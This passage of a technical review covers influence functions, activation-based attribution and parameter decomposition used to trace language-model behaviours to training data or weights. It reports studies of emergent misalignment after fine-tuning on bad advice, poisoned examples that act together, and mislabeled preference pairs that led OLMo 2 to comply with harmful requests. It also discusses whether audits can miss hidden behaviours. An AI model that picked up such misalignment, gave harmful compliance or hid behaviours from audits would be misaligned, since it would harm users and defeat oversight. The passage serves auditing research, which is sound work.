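Dai and colleagues then retrained without these sentences, using the same initial weights and data order. As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. On test sentences they had not used to compute the scores, removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon and seed. The additional drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

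Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest for shared vocabulary did less damage. Removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points but lowered scores on the others by only 0.3. Most surprisingly, for the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 direct examples did less harm than removing 60,000 influential sentences without the construction.

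For grammar, then, many apparent misses are probably real influences. This fits Sindlinger and colleagues' finding that sentences with related pronouns ranked highly for reflexives. But Dai and colleagues tested large groups, and a group of 60,000 sentences can have a strong effect even if thousands of them contribute nothing. Their result therefore doesn't show that any particular sentence's score is accurate.

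For facts the question is still open. Some evidence suggests that models learn them indirectly. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a fact, and sentences that mentioned only one unless that name was too common. Of the facts the full model got right, the model trained on the filtered text still got 61 of 113 right for the main corpus and 398 of 659 for Wikipedia. Some of these may be lucky guesses from a short list of options, or facts stated in a form the filter missed, but the sentences that state a fact evidently weren't always necessary.

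There is also evidence of plain error, such as the podcast advertisement for Cadillac. An experiment like Dai and colleagues' could distinguish such errors from real influence. For a fact about Warsaw, one would train three groups of models: one without the sentences that TrackStar ranks highest but that don't state the fact, one without the same number of sentences that do state it, and one without random sentences about Warsaw. If only the second group lost the fact, the scores would be wrong. This should be feasible in small models, since repeating all of Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments would take only about 730 GPU-hours. It would also be worth trying observables that represent a concept instead of the loss on an answer.

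### How far the tests are from frontier models

The strongest evidence comes from very small models. The largest model in the removal experiments has 356 million weights, and OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion has more than 300 times as many. The smaller model was trained on 5.6 billion tokens, whereas Ruis and colleagues noted in 2024 that leading models already trained on trillions. Today's frontier models train on at least hundreds of times more data than any model on which researchers have checked pretraining influence by removal. The studies of models with 8 and 35 billion weights come closer in size, but they include no pretraining runs with documents removed.

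How accuracy would change with scale is hard to predict because the existing trends conflict. Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the fact as models grew and were trained on more text. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, precision for reflexives was markedly higher for the models trained on less text, and related constructions took up more of the top ten as training increased. If larger models learn more from indirect evidence, checking whether a retrieved document contains the behaviour will become a less useful test of the scores, and retraining, the better test, will take even more compute.

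## Can influence scores find the data behind an unwanted behaviour?

Few people can afford to repeat a pretraining run with documents removed. But many unwanted behaviours come from fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, which a researcher can repeat dozens of times. This makes it practical to check influence scores by retraining, usually as follows:

1. Choose an observable that stands for the behaviour.
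2. Score every training example by its influence on the observable, and rank the examples.
3. Remove the highest-ranked examples, or add extra copies of them. As a control, do the same with an equal number of random examples.
4. Retrain from the same starting point, ideally with several seeds.
5. Measure the behaviour itself, for instance by counting harmful answers to a fixed set of questions.

The scores are only predictions until step 4. There, the comparison with random removal gives causal evidence about the removed examples as a group, as in the grammar experiments of Dai and colleagues. The same test can be used on examples selected by a classifier or a keyword search.

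### Which bad advice makes a model harmful?

A language model fine-tuned on narrow bad material, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, often starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether all the bad examples contribute equally to it. They used three datasets of 5,900 examples each, with wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education, and fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on one dataset at a time with LoRA.

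They then asked the model 44 other questions ten times each, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers from 0 to 9 for how well they fitted human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, the grader considered more than 95% of the answers aligned. After fine-tuning on the career advice, about 45% were misaligned.

Such a grade isn't differentiable with respect to the model's weights, so Paulo and colleagues built their observable from the answers' log-probabilities. Suppose three answers to a question get grades of 1, 4 and 7. Subtracting the mean leaves −3, 0 and 3, which become the coefficients on the gradients of the three answers' log-probabilities. Whatever the good and bad answers have in common, such as the use of English, largely cancels out.

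They scored the training examples with both EK-FAC and plain gradient similarity, rescaling every gradient to length one. For each selection of data, they retrained 12 times, using four seeds and three data orders. The table gives approximate results for the career advice. WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers without access to the model under study.

| Removed from the training data | Misaligned answers |
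|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| A random 20% | 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence (EK-FAC) | 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| The 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| The 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

The drop to 40% is modest, presumably because every example in the dataset is bad advice and the remaining 80% is enough to cause the behaviour. Selecting small subsets had more effect. When Paulo and colleagues trained on 5% of the data, about 300 examples, one selection led to a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another to 20%.

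They also divided the data into tenths by influence and trained a separate model on each. The top tenth produced a rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the bottom tenth produced one about 20 points lower. The rate didn't fall at every step in between, but it trended downward across the whole range, so the scores were informative for examples with middling scores as well as extreme ones.

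EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity, and Paulo and colleagues used gradient similarity, which is much faster, for their tests on other models. Curvature added little here, though it had clearly helped in Sindlinger and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

Influence differed from harmfulness in a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth, even though EK-FAC's selection included some good advice.

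It's less clear what makes an example influential. Many of the top-ranked examples gave absurd advice. One told a paralegal who wanted to move into tech to get certified in typewriting. Examples near the bottom of the ranking often gave advice that was merely weak, such as recommending a beginner's Excel course to an experienced analyst who had asked about risk analysis. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence did.

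Part of the explanation may be that some examples teach less. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset. The scores may therefore partly measure how well an example teaches bad career advice rather than harmfulness in general.

Searching for examples on the same topic as the harmful answer would not be a good substitute for influence scores. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin and Ustaomeroglu, 2026) found that emergent misalignment spreads more to prompts that share a task with the fine-tuning data than to prompts that share its subject.

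The rankings also depend on the model. Gradient-similarity scores from different seeds of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for the other two datasets. Filtering one model's data with another's scores still worked, but generally less well. An auditor should therefore compute the scores on the audited model rather than on a smaller or more convenient one.

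### Why the choice of observable matters

The usual observable is the loss on one harmful answer, but that loss also depends on parts of the answer that aren't harmful. Suppose its gradient is (1, 3), where the first coordinate is along a direction that makes the model more vengeful and the second is along one that makes it write more about law. A training example that urges violence has gradient (2, 0), and one that gives tax advice has gradient (0, 1). Ignoring curvature, their scores are the dot products, 2 and 3, so the tax advice ranks higher. An observable that measures only vengefulness has gradient (1, 0), which gives scores of 2 and 0.

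*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) defines such an observable as φ = v · a(x). Here a(x) is the list of activations in one layer when the model reads the text x, and v is a direction in activation space that stands for a trait. This direction can come from a probe, a simple classifier that separates the activations of texts with and without the trait, or from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that each tend to have a recognizable meaning. The gradient of φ then replaces the gradient of the loss in the influence formula, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

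In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with instructions for an attack, and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by the features they activated and added up the influence scores in each group. When they measured influence on the loss, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. When they measured influence on a direction for "evil" instead, the top groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of those groups' influence came from the harmful half of the data.

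Kowal and colleagues also report that the top "evil" feature had a score nearly 2,000 times that of the top feature from the loss. That ratio means little, since a loss and an activation have different units and doubling v would double every score. Judging a search for evil by how evil its results look is also somewhat circular. Retraining is the better test. Across four datasets, two traits and two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, removing the examples ranked highest by the concept-based scores worked better than removing those ranked highest using the loss. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half was bad medical advice, insecure code, misaligned opinions or mistakes in mathematics.

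The same study also shows how influence relates to much cheaper methods:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. The score becomes a dot product of two gradients.
2. By the chain rule, this product equals vᵀJJ′ᵀu, where u is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. J and J′ record how the weights affect the activations on the test text and on the training text. Replacing JJ′ᵀ with the identity leaves vᵀu.
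3. Replace u with the activations on the training answer minus those on the answer the model would have given itself. Dropping the second term leaves v · a, the projection of the training text onto the trait.

The third step is a loose argument, since a gradient is not the same as a difference in activations. Still, the final version took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while concept influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to fit the curvature. The final version often worked about as well as concept influence when the training data resembled the test questions. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which look nothing like evil.

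On real data the advantage of concept influence was smaller. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations, 2% to 3% of them toxic. The model's evil score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 0.5 to 2.3, and its instruction-following score rose from 38 to 67. The simple projection did best. A model fine-tuned on only the 5% of the data that the projection ranked safest still scored 67 for instruction following but only 0.8 for evil. Concept influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions for very small selections and better for selections above 10%.

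These observables all require an auditor to know which trait to look for. Paulo and colleagues instead contrast good and bad answers, which takes less preparation because the auditor needs a way to grade answers but doesn't need a direction inside the model.

### Tracing a component instead of an answer

An observable can also describe a part of the network. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, back to training data. They focused on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again.

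Their observable measures how well a head performs its function on a set of test sequences. They compute all gradients and the EK-FAC curvature with respect to that head's weights alone, which saves computation but leaves out indirect effects. For example, an induction head relies on earlier heads that record which token came before, and the scores omit any improvement a training example makes to those earlier heads.

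Chen and colleagues tested the scores on Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. They scored every training sequence from the period in which the heads form, selected at most 10% of them, and retrained the models with the original seeds and data order. Ignoring the gradients of the selected sequences delayed or weakened the heads, while inserting extra copies of the sequences made the heads form earlier. Doing the same with random sequences had hardly any effect.

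Many of the top sequences were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, database entries and strings of the same few characters. The pattern seems to matter more than the text itself. Chen and colleagues used the scores from the smallest model to have a language model write code that generates similar sequences, and this synthetic data sped up the formation of induction heads in the larger models too. The models' ability to learn from examples in their prompts rose and fell with the heads, which supports the older hypothesis that this ability depends on them.

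However, the heads ended up similarly strong with or without the selected data. The top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence, but induction scores still rose noticeably when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of all sequences. They conclude that the data with the highest scores mainly affect how fast the heads form, while the heads' eventual formation is a "collective property" of the training data. For an audit of a finished model, a high score for an example therefore isn't enough to show that a component would be missing without it. Chen and colleagues also scored data for OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights, but didn't retrain those models because it would have taken too much compute.

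### Examples act together

The main objection to tracing a behaviour in this way is that each score measures the effect of one example, while models learn from many at once. Part of the problem is that adding individual scores can misestimate the effect of removing a group. In the four-number example, the influence function predicts that removing 10 lowers the mean by 1.5 and that removing 3 raises it by 0.25, for a total change of −1.25. Removing both changes the mean from 4 to 1.5, a drop of 2.5. The predicted change is half the true one because the two removed numbers supplied half the curvature. If one removed a fifth of a dataset, the same error would make the prediction 20% too small, which is tolerable, and it would not change the ranking of groups of equal size.

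Interactions between examples are harder to deal with, because they can change the ranking. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can have a strong effect once a developer mixes them with similar clean examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that data well aligned in its original context can still make a model misaligned, and warns that filtering examples one at a time may not be enough. Paulo and colleagues' results also point to interactions, because training on a random 5% of the bad advice gave slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. That could not happen if each example added a fixed share of the misalignment.

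Influence scores partly avoid this objection. A person who reads training examples one by one sees each in isolation, but the scores come from a model trained on the whole mixture, so the other examples have shaped the gradients and the curvature. The scores are valid only for small changes to that mixture, so after removing a lot of data, an auditor would do better to retrain and rescore the remaining data than to keep working down the old list.

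Retraining also measures a group's effect directly, including interactions, so the scores only have to select the right examples. In Paulo and colleagues' test on separate tenths, the order roughly held even when each tenth was the whole training set, which is reassuring. Kowal and colleagues also removed whole groups of examples that activated the same features. Selecting with concept-based scores again changed the model's behaviour more than selecting with loss-based ones.

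The problem is more serious when no small group of examples causes the behaviour. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on 25,000 ordinary examples and studied seven habits that appeared, such as presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the data for each habit using EK-FAC, probes, activations and a language model that read every document. Removing the top 10% reduced the habit no more than removing a random 10%, except for refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often.

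Rosser and Lee then trained on coding problems alone, and most of the habits appeared anyway. They suspect that the model had already learned an assistant-like character in earlier training, and that almost any fine-tuning data can bring it out. If so, no method could have found the responsible fine-tuning examples, because there were none. Refusal, again the exception, did not increase with coding problems alone, but it returned when they added the documents ranked highest for it.

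The scores may also have been poor. To check their methods, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 benign conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Financial advice removed | Benign examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
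| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |

The evaluation used 800 answers per model, so the gap between EK-FAC and random removal could easily be due to chance. EK-FAC removed more of the financial advice than the activation method did, but reduced misalignment much less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that EK-FAC picks out the bad examples that matter most, as it seemed to do for Paulo and colleagues. Their results deserve more weight because they rest on 12 training runs per selection, but EK-FAC evidently doesn't work equally well in every setup. When the harm is visible in the text, it is hard to do better than having a language model read the data. Influence scores are more useful when the examples all look equally bad, or when the harmful ones look innocent.

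### What laboratories have reported

Influence functions for large language models came out of research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. When Grosse and colleagues published their results in 2023, the company wrote that it was even more excited about extending the method to fine-tuning, because its alignment methods depend on fine-tuning. More recent investigations by developers show alternatives to influence functions.

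*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes work at OpenAI that traces misaligned answers to features inside the model instead of to training examples. Anthropic has described reducing harmful behaviour in models that act as agents by trying several changes to training and comparing the results. One of these changes, adding tool descriptions to training conversations where the tools were of no use, substantially reduced the behaviour. Such comparisons provide causal evidence without influence scores, but the developer has to guess which changes are worth trying.

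*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is the most complete public case of tracing a behaviour that nobody had planted. The study used open training data from Ai2, the institute that develops the OLMo models. During preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused, if they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

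Xiao and Aranguri computed the average difference in activations between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals. They then searched for training pairs whose accepted and rejected answers differed in the same direction. In many of the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so the labels were probably reversed. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the data from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%.

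When Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs, the activation method beat both a language-model judge and the gradient-based LESS, but the other two did better at the smallest removal they tried. Scoring with the activation method took about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for LESS. They did not test EK-FAC, so we don't know whether curvature would have helped. The result fits Rosser and Lee's finding that refusal is easier to change through the data than other behaviours are. Goodfire could confirm the cause only because Ai2 had published both the data and the model from before preference training.

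## Can a behaviour be tied to particular directions in the weights?

An auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data can't trace a behaviour to training examples. The auditor may still be able to find which part of the weights carries the behaviour, because the loss can be flat along a direction for most inputs and sharply curved for a few. In the two-weight example, one input in a million supplied all the curvature along b. Measuring that curvature separately for each input would show which one it was.

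If the auditor already suspects a direction, testing it takes one Hessian-vector product per input. Finding the direction is harder, but first derivatives are enough for the search. The auditor can replace the usual loss with a divergence that measures how far the model's output probabilities move from those of the trained model. As with the proximal Bregman response, the trained weights minimise this divergence by construction. For a single input, its Hessian at those weights is the Gauss-Newton term JᵀAJ, where J holds the first derivatives of the outputs. A direction is therefore flat for that input exactly when a small step along it leaves the output probabilities unchanged to first order.

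### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, search for such directions using only gradients. Their method, L3D, pairs each input x with a randomly chosen input r and computes the gradient of the divergence between the two outputs. Changing the weights along this gradient moves the output on x towards or away from the output on r. By the chain rule, the gradient is Jᵀ multiplied by a vector, so it lies in the span of the directions that are sharp for x.

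The objective is to find a set of directions, which they call subnetworks, such that a few of them can approximately rebuild the gradient for any pair. Training repeats five steps:

1. Compute the gradient g for each pair in a batch.
2. Multiply g by a learned matrix V_in to get one coefficient per subnetwork.
3. Keep the largest 10% of the coefficients in the batch and set the others to zero.
4. Multiply by a second learned matrix V_out, whose columns are the subnetworks, to get a rebuilt gradient ĝ.
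5. Adjust both matrices to reduce ‖g − ĝ‖/‖g‖.

Chrisman and colleagues first tried L3D on small networks they had trained to do several separate computations, so they knew what the subnetworks should be. One network compressed five input features into two hidden units. L3D found one subnetwork per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. In a network that computed weighted sums of ten inputs, the computations shared weights, but the coefficients estimated from the subnetworks still matched the true ones closely (r² = 0.92). For a deeper network that squared each of five inputs, the error was 32%, though each subnetwork still corresponded to one input. Moving the weights along a subnetwork mainly changed the matching output, and other outputs changed noticeably only after large moves.

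They then split one attention block of a language model with 8 million weights, trained on children's stories, into 100 subnetworks. Many had a recognizable role. One mostly affected the word after "Once upon", and another the word after "Thank". But the reconstruction error was 40%, so an auditor who found no subnetwork for a behaviour couldn't conclude that the behaviour was absent. For a block of an image classifier, the error was lower, at 23%, but the subnetworks were harder to interpret.

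L3D also assumes that the gradient at the trained weights is a good predictor of the effects of larger weight changes. A subnetwork gives the direction in which to move the weights to change a computation, but not how far to move them to remove it.

### Splitting the weights into components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, decompose the weights themselves. They give the example of a model that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights storing this fact may be scattered over many layers, but together they form a single vector in weight space, and subtracting that vector should change nothing on inputs that don't use the fact. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), places three demands on the components:

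- They add up to the model's weights.
- As few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- Each is simple, meaning that it spans few layers and has low rank.

To meet the second demand, APD estimates how much each component matters on each input. It uses a first-order attribution, which multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to the weights by the component and needs no Hessian. It then runs the model with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. The attribution can be very inaccurate when a component is large. In the network with output w₁w₂ and both weights at 1, it predicts that removing both weights will lower the output by 2, but the output falls by only 1.

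In three toy models, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) recovered the expected components with only small errors. One of these models computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread each function over several layers. But each component has as many parameters as the whole model, and the attributions need a backward pass for every output. This takes too much compute for a language model, which has an output for every token in its large vocabulary.

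*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaces the large components with rank-one matrices, each a column times a row within a single weight matrix. These subcomponents can outnumber the matrix's rows and columns, so they can represent computations that share weights. The method also replaces gradient attributions with a second network that learns to predict which subcomponents an input needs. During training, it tests these predictions by removing random amounts of the other subcomponents.

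Removing all the unneeded subcomponents at once would be too weak a check. If one adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, even though the model uses both. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes the check stricter by also searching for the removals that damage the model's output most. The paper used this version, called VPD, to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The decomposition left out the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors, which hold more than half of the weights. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, with an average of 205 used at each token.

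The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with a predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

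The subcomponents meant to explain the model's behaviour predict text only as well as the original model did after 8% of its training. Much of what the model learned later, possibly including rare behaviours, may be in the parts left out. The decomposition also withstood only a limited search for subcomponents whose removal would do damage. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue, however, that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

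They also edited some of the subcomponents by hand, which changed how the model predicts emotions as they intended. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, reports better results after restricting training to the one subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. These demonstrations are small, but they test the components by changing the model instead of just reading the texts that activate them.

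The first results from applying VPD to larger models were poor, although its developers had called it "more-or-less ready" for such models in the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models. They then asked a language model judge to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated a different component. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With VPD's components, the judge was right 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B.

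With their own method, ASPD, it was right 68%, 62% and 57% of the time. ASPD ties each component to a feature in the model's activations and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the model's final output. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD, which Cao and colleagues had to tune themselves. ASPD also drops the requirement that the components add up to the weights, so an audit could miss a hidden behaviour in whatever the components leave out.

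| Method | How it finds the parts an input uses | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|
| L3D | first-order gradients of a divergence | one block of an 8-million-weight language model |
| APD | first-order attributions | toy models |
| Stochastic version | learned predictions and random removals | one layer of GPT-2 small |
| VPD | learned predictions, random and worst-case removals | the four layers of a 67-million-weight language model, with about 28 million of its weights |
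| ASPD | features in the activations | one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, or all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small |

### Counting effective parameters

When many eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero, second derivatives can't show how much freedom the weights have. The losses w² and w⁴ both have their minimum at w = 0, but the second derivative there is 2 for w² and 0 for w⁴. The Hessian alone therefore can't distinguish the weight in w⁴ from one that has no effect on the loss.

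The local learning coefficient separates these cases by measuring how the volume of good settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define V(ε) as the volume of weights near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the coefficient. For w², the loss stays below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the condition is |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the allowed range by a factor of 100 for w² and by only 10 for w⁴. A weight that the loss ignores has λ = 0. If all d weights matter quadratically, λ is d/2, so one can read 2λ as an effective number of parameters.

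Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. In the network with output w₁w₂, rescaling raised the nonzero eigenvalue from 2 to about 100, but λ is 1/2 at both settings. A developer therefore can't disguise a model's λ by rescaling the weights. However, λ doesn't distinguish sharp quadratic directions from shallow ones. In the two-weight example, a and b each contribute 1/2, although one is ten thousand times sharper.

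In practice λ has to be estimated, and the estimate loses some of this protection. Lau and colleagues draw weights near the trained ones with Langevin sampling, average the rise in loss, and multiply by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. For a quadratic loss with eigenvalues μᵢ, such an estimate equals

½ Σᵢ sμᵢ/(1 + sμᵢ),

where s is larger when the samples may spread further or when the loss counts more heavily. With the eigenvalues 100 and 0.01, the estimate is 0.5 at s = 1 and 0.995 at s = 10,000. The same model thus appears to have one effective parameter or two, depending on the settings. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that nothing guarantees that Langevin sampling will converge.

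Researchers can also vary the weights of just one component, or measure the loss on one kind of data. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) does both in small transformers with two attention layers. The heads' coefficients were similar early in training and then diverged. By the end, heads that ran simple algorithms, such as matching brackets, had lower coefficients than heads that had memorized common word sequences. This makes sense if memorizing many sequences constrains more of the weights.

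The best test in a larger model is in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). They used interventions, without curvature, to identify 26 components of Pythia-1B that complete nested brackets. They then estimated the coefficient for each of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. The coefficient's rank correlation with the effect of removing each component was 0.64 on the bracket task but only 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, where they had not identified the circuit.

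Ji and colleagues' results also raise doubts about whether the coefficient adds much to ordinary curvature. Under standard settings, Langevin sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained model. When they kept the samples where predictions held, the contribution from fourth-order terms, the kind that distinguish w⁴ from an unused weight, was typically about 0.03% of the quadratic part. A much simpler measure, the curvature of the divergence as a component's output is scaled up or down, tracked the components' importance over training with a partial rank correlation of 0.98. This agreement isn't surprising, because scaling an output down slightly is close to removing a little of the component.

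The same sampling can link components to data. A susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where ℓ is the loss on one token in its context, L is the average loss, and φ is an observable for one component. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses the rise in the average loss when only that component's weights move. This is much like the Bayesian influence function, with an observable that describes a component instead of an answer. In a model with 3 million weights, it linked repeated patterns in text to the induction heads.

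Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters of tokens that affected the heads similarly, such as exponents in formulas and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, and the clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities to reduce biases in reward models, which grade answers during training. The clusters show an auditor which kinds of text a model treats alike, but a head is a large part of the model compared with a single direction.

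### A formula for stored content

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram* (not the group behind ASAM), derive a formula for the part of a weight matrix W that stores chosen content. They run the model on texts with the content and on other texts, and record the inputs x that reach the matrix. Σ⁺ is the sum of xxᵀ over the first group and Σ⁻ the sum over the second. They want a part W⁺ that acts like W on the first group and does nothing on the second. Minimizing the squared error on both gives

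W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)⁻¹.

If the chosen texts contribute 90% of the signal along one input direction and 10% along another, subtracting W⁺ shrinks the weights on the first direction by 90% and those on the second by 10%. The calculation needs one forward pass and no gradients.

Kwon and colleagues connect this to curvature through K-FAC's approximation of the Fisher, G ⊗ A. If G, the factor from the gradients at the layer's outputs, is a multiple of the identity matrix, subtracting W⁺ is a natural-gradient step (a gradient step multiplied by the inverse Fisher). This assumes that predictions are equally sensitive to every output of the layer. They chose this assumption as the least informative one because, they say, gradient information is unavailable for a finished model. But K-FAC can compute G for any finished model by drawing labels from the model's predictions.

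The assumption is certainly false in a classifier's last layer. When there are two classes, each with probability 0.5, G has the rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), so its eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0. One eigenvalue is 0 because adding the same number to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Kwon and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't need the assumption. This is right as long as G is the same for both groups of texts, because G then cancels out of the minimization. G doesn't cancel if the layer's outputs matter more on the chosen texts. Suppose a layer has one weight and its inputs are equally strong for both groups. The formula assigns half of that weight to the content. If the curvature at the output is 99 times as large on the chosen texts, weighting the errors by curvature would assign 99% instead. Unless the layer's inputs also differ between the groups, the formula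 therefore misses the kind of direction this search is meant to find, one that is flat for most texts and sharp for a few.

The method still works reasonably well. In image classifiers, subtracting the part of the weights tied to one class removed that class and largely spared the others. Kwon and colleagues also tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU, a benchmark for making models forget facts about invented authors. Their edit reduced the exact-memorization score to 0.028, compared with 0.095 for the best gradient-based method (lower is better). But it scored only 0.65 on a privacy measure where a model trained without the deleted texts gets 1, and the best method scored 0.95. The edit seems to have removed the wording of the texts more thoroughly than other traces of them.

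### Checking a direction in a large model

In a toy model, researchers can compare the directions they find with the computations they built in. Nobody has a known set of computations to compare against for a large language model, and a direction that looks meaningful in a list of example texts may have little to do with how the model works. The main substitute is ablation, in which researchers remove the suspected part, check whether the behaviour disappears while others remain, and compare the result with removing a random part of the same size.

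The random comparison matters because removing almost anything does some damage. Ji and colleagues removed the part of the components' outputs that tracks open brackets, and accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts with the same number of dimensions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. Cao and colleagues deleted the components that a first-order estimate linked to a chosen activation feature. In Qwen-3-8B, the resulting change was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as the change from deleting random components. With VPD's components the ratio was 0.9, so they did no better than random ones.

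Earlier work occasionally provides a partial check on the components a method finds. Researchers had mapped the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Cao and colleagues found components that matched several of the known steps, and deleting one pair suppressed the attention pattern that keeps the model from repeating "John". Some other components remained only partly understood, even in this well-studied case.

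An auditor who ablates one component at a time can also miss a behaviour that the model stores in several places, because each component may seem unimportant on its own. In Pythia-1B, removing all eight attention heads of the first layer together did far more damage than the total from removing each one alone. Curvature also failed to capture this joint effect. Over training, changes in the heads' summed curvature correlated with changes in the sum of their individual effects (0.71), but not with changes in their joint effect (0.03).

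A researcher could test a decomposition method against a known answer in a larger model. They could use LoRA to teach the model a new behaviour, merge the added matrices into its weights, and check whether decomposing the merged weights recovers those matrices.

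## Can curvature separate recall from general ability?

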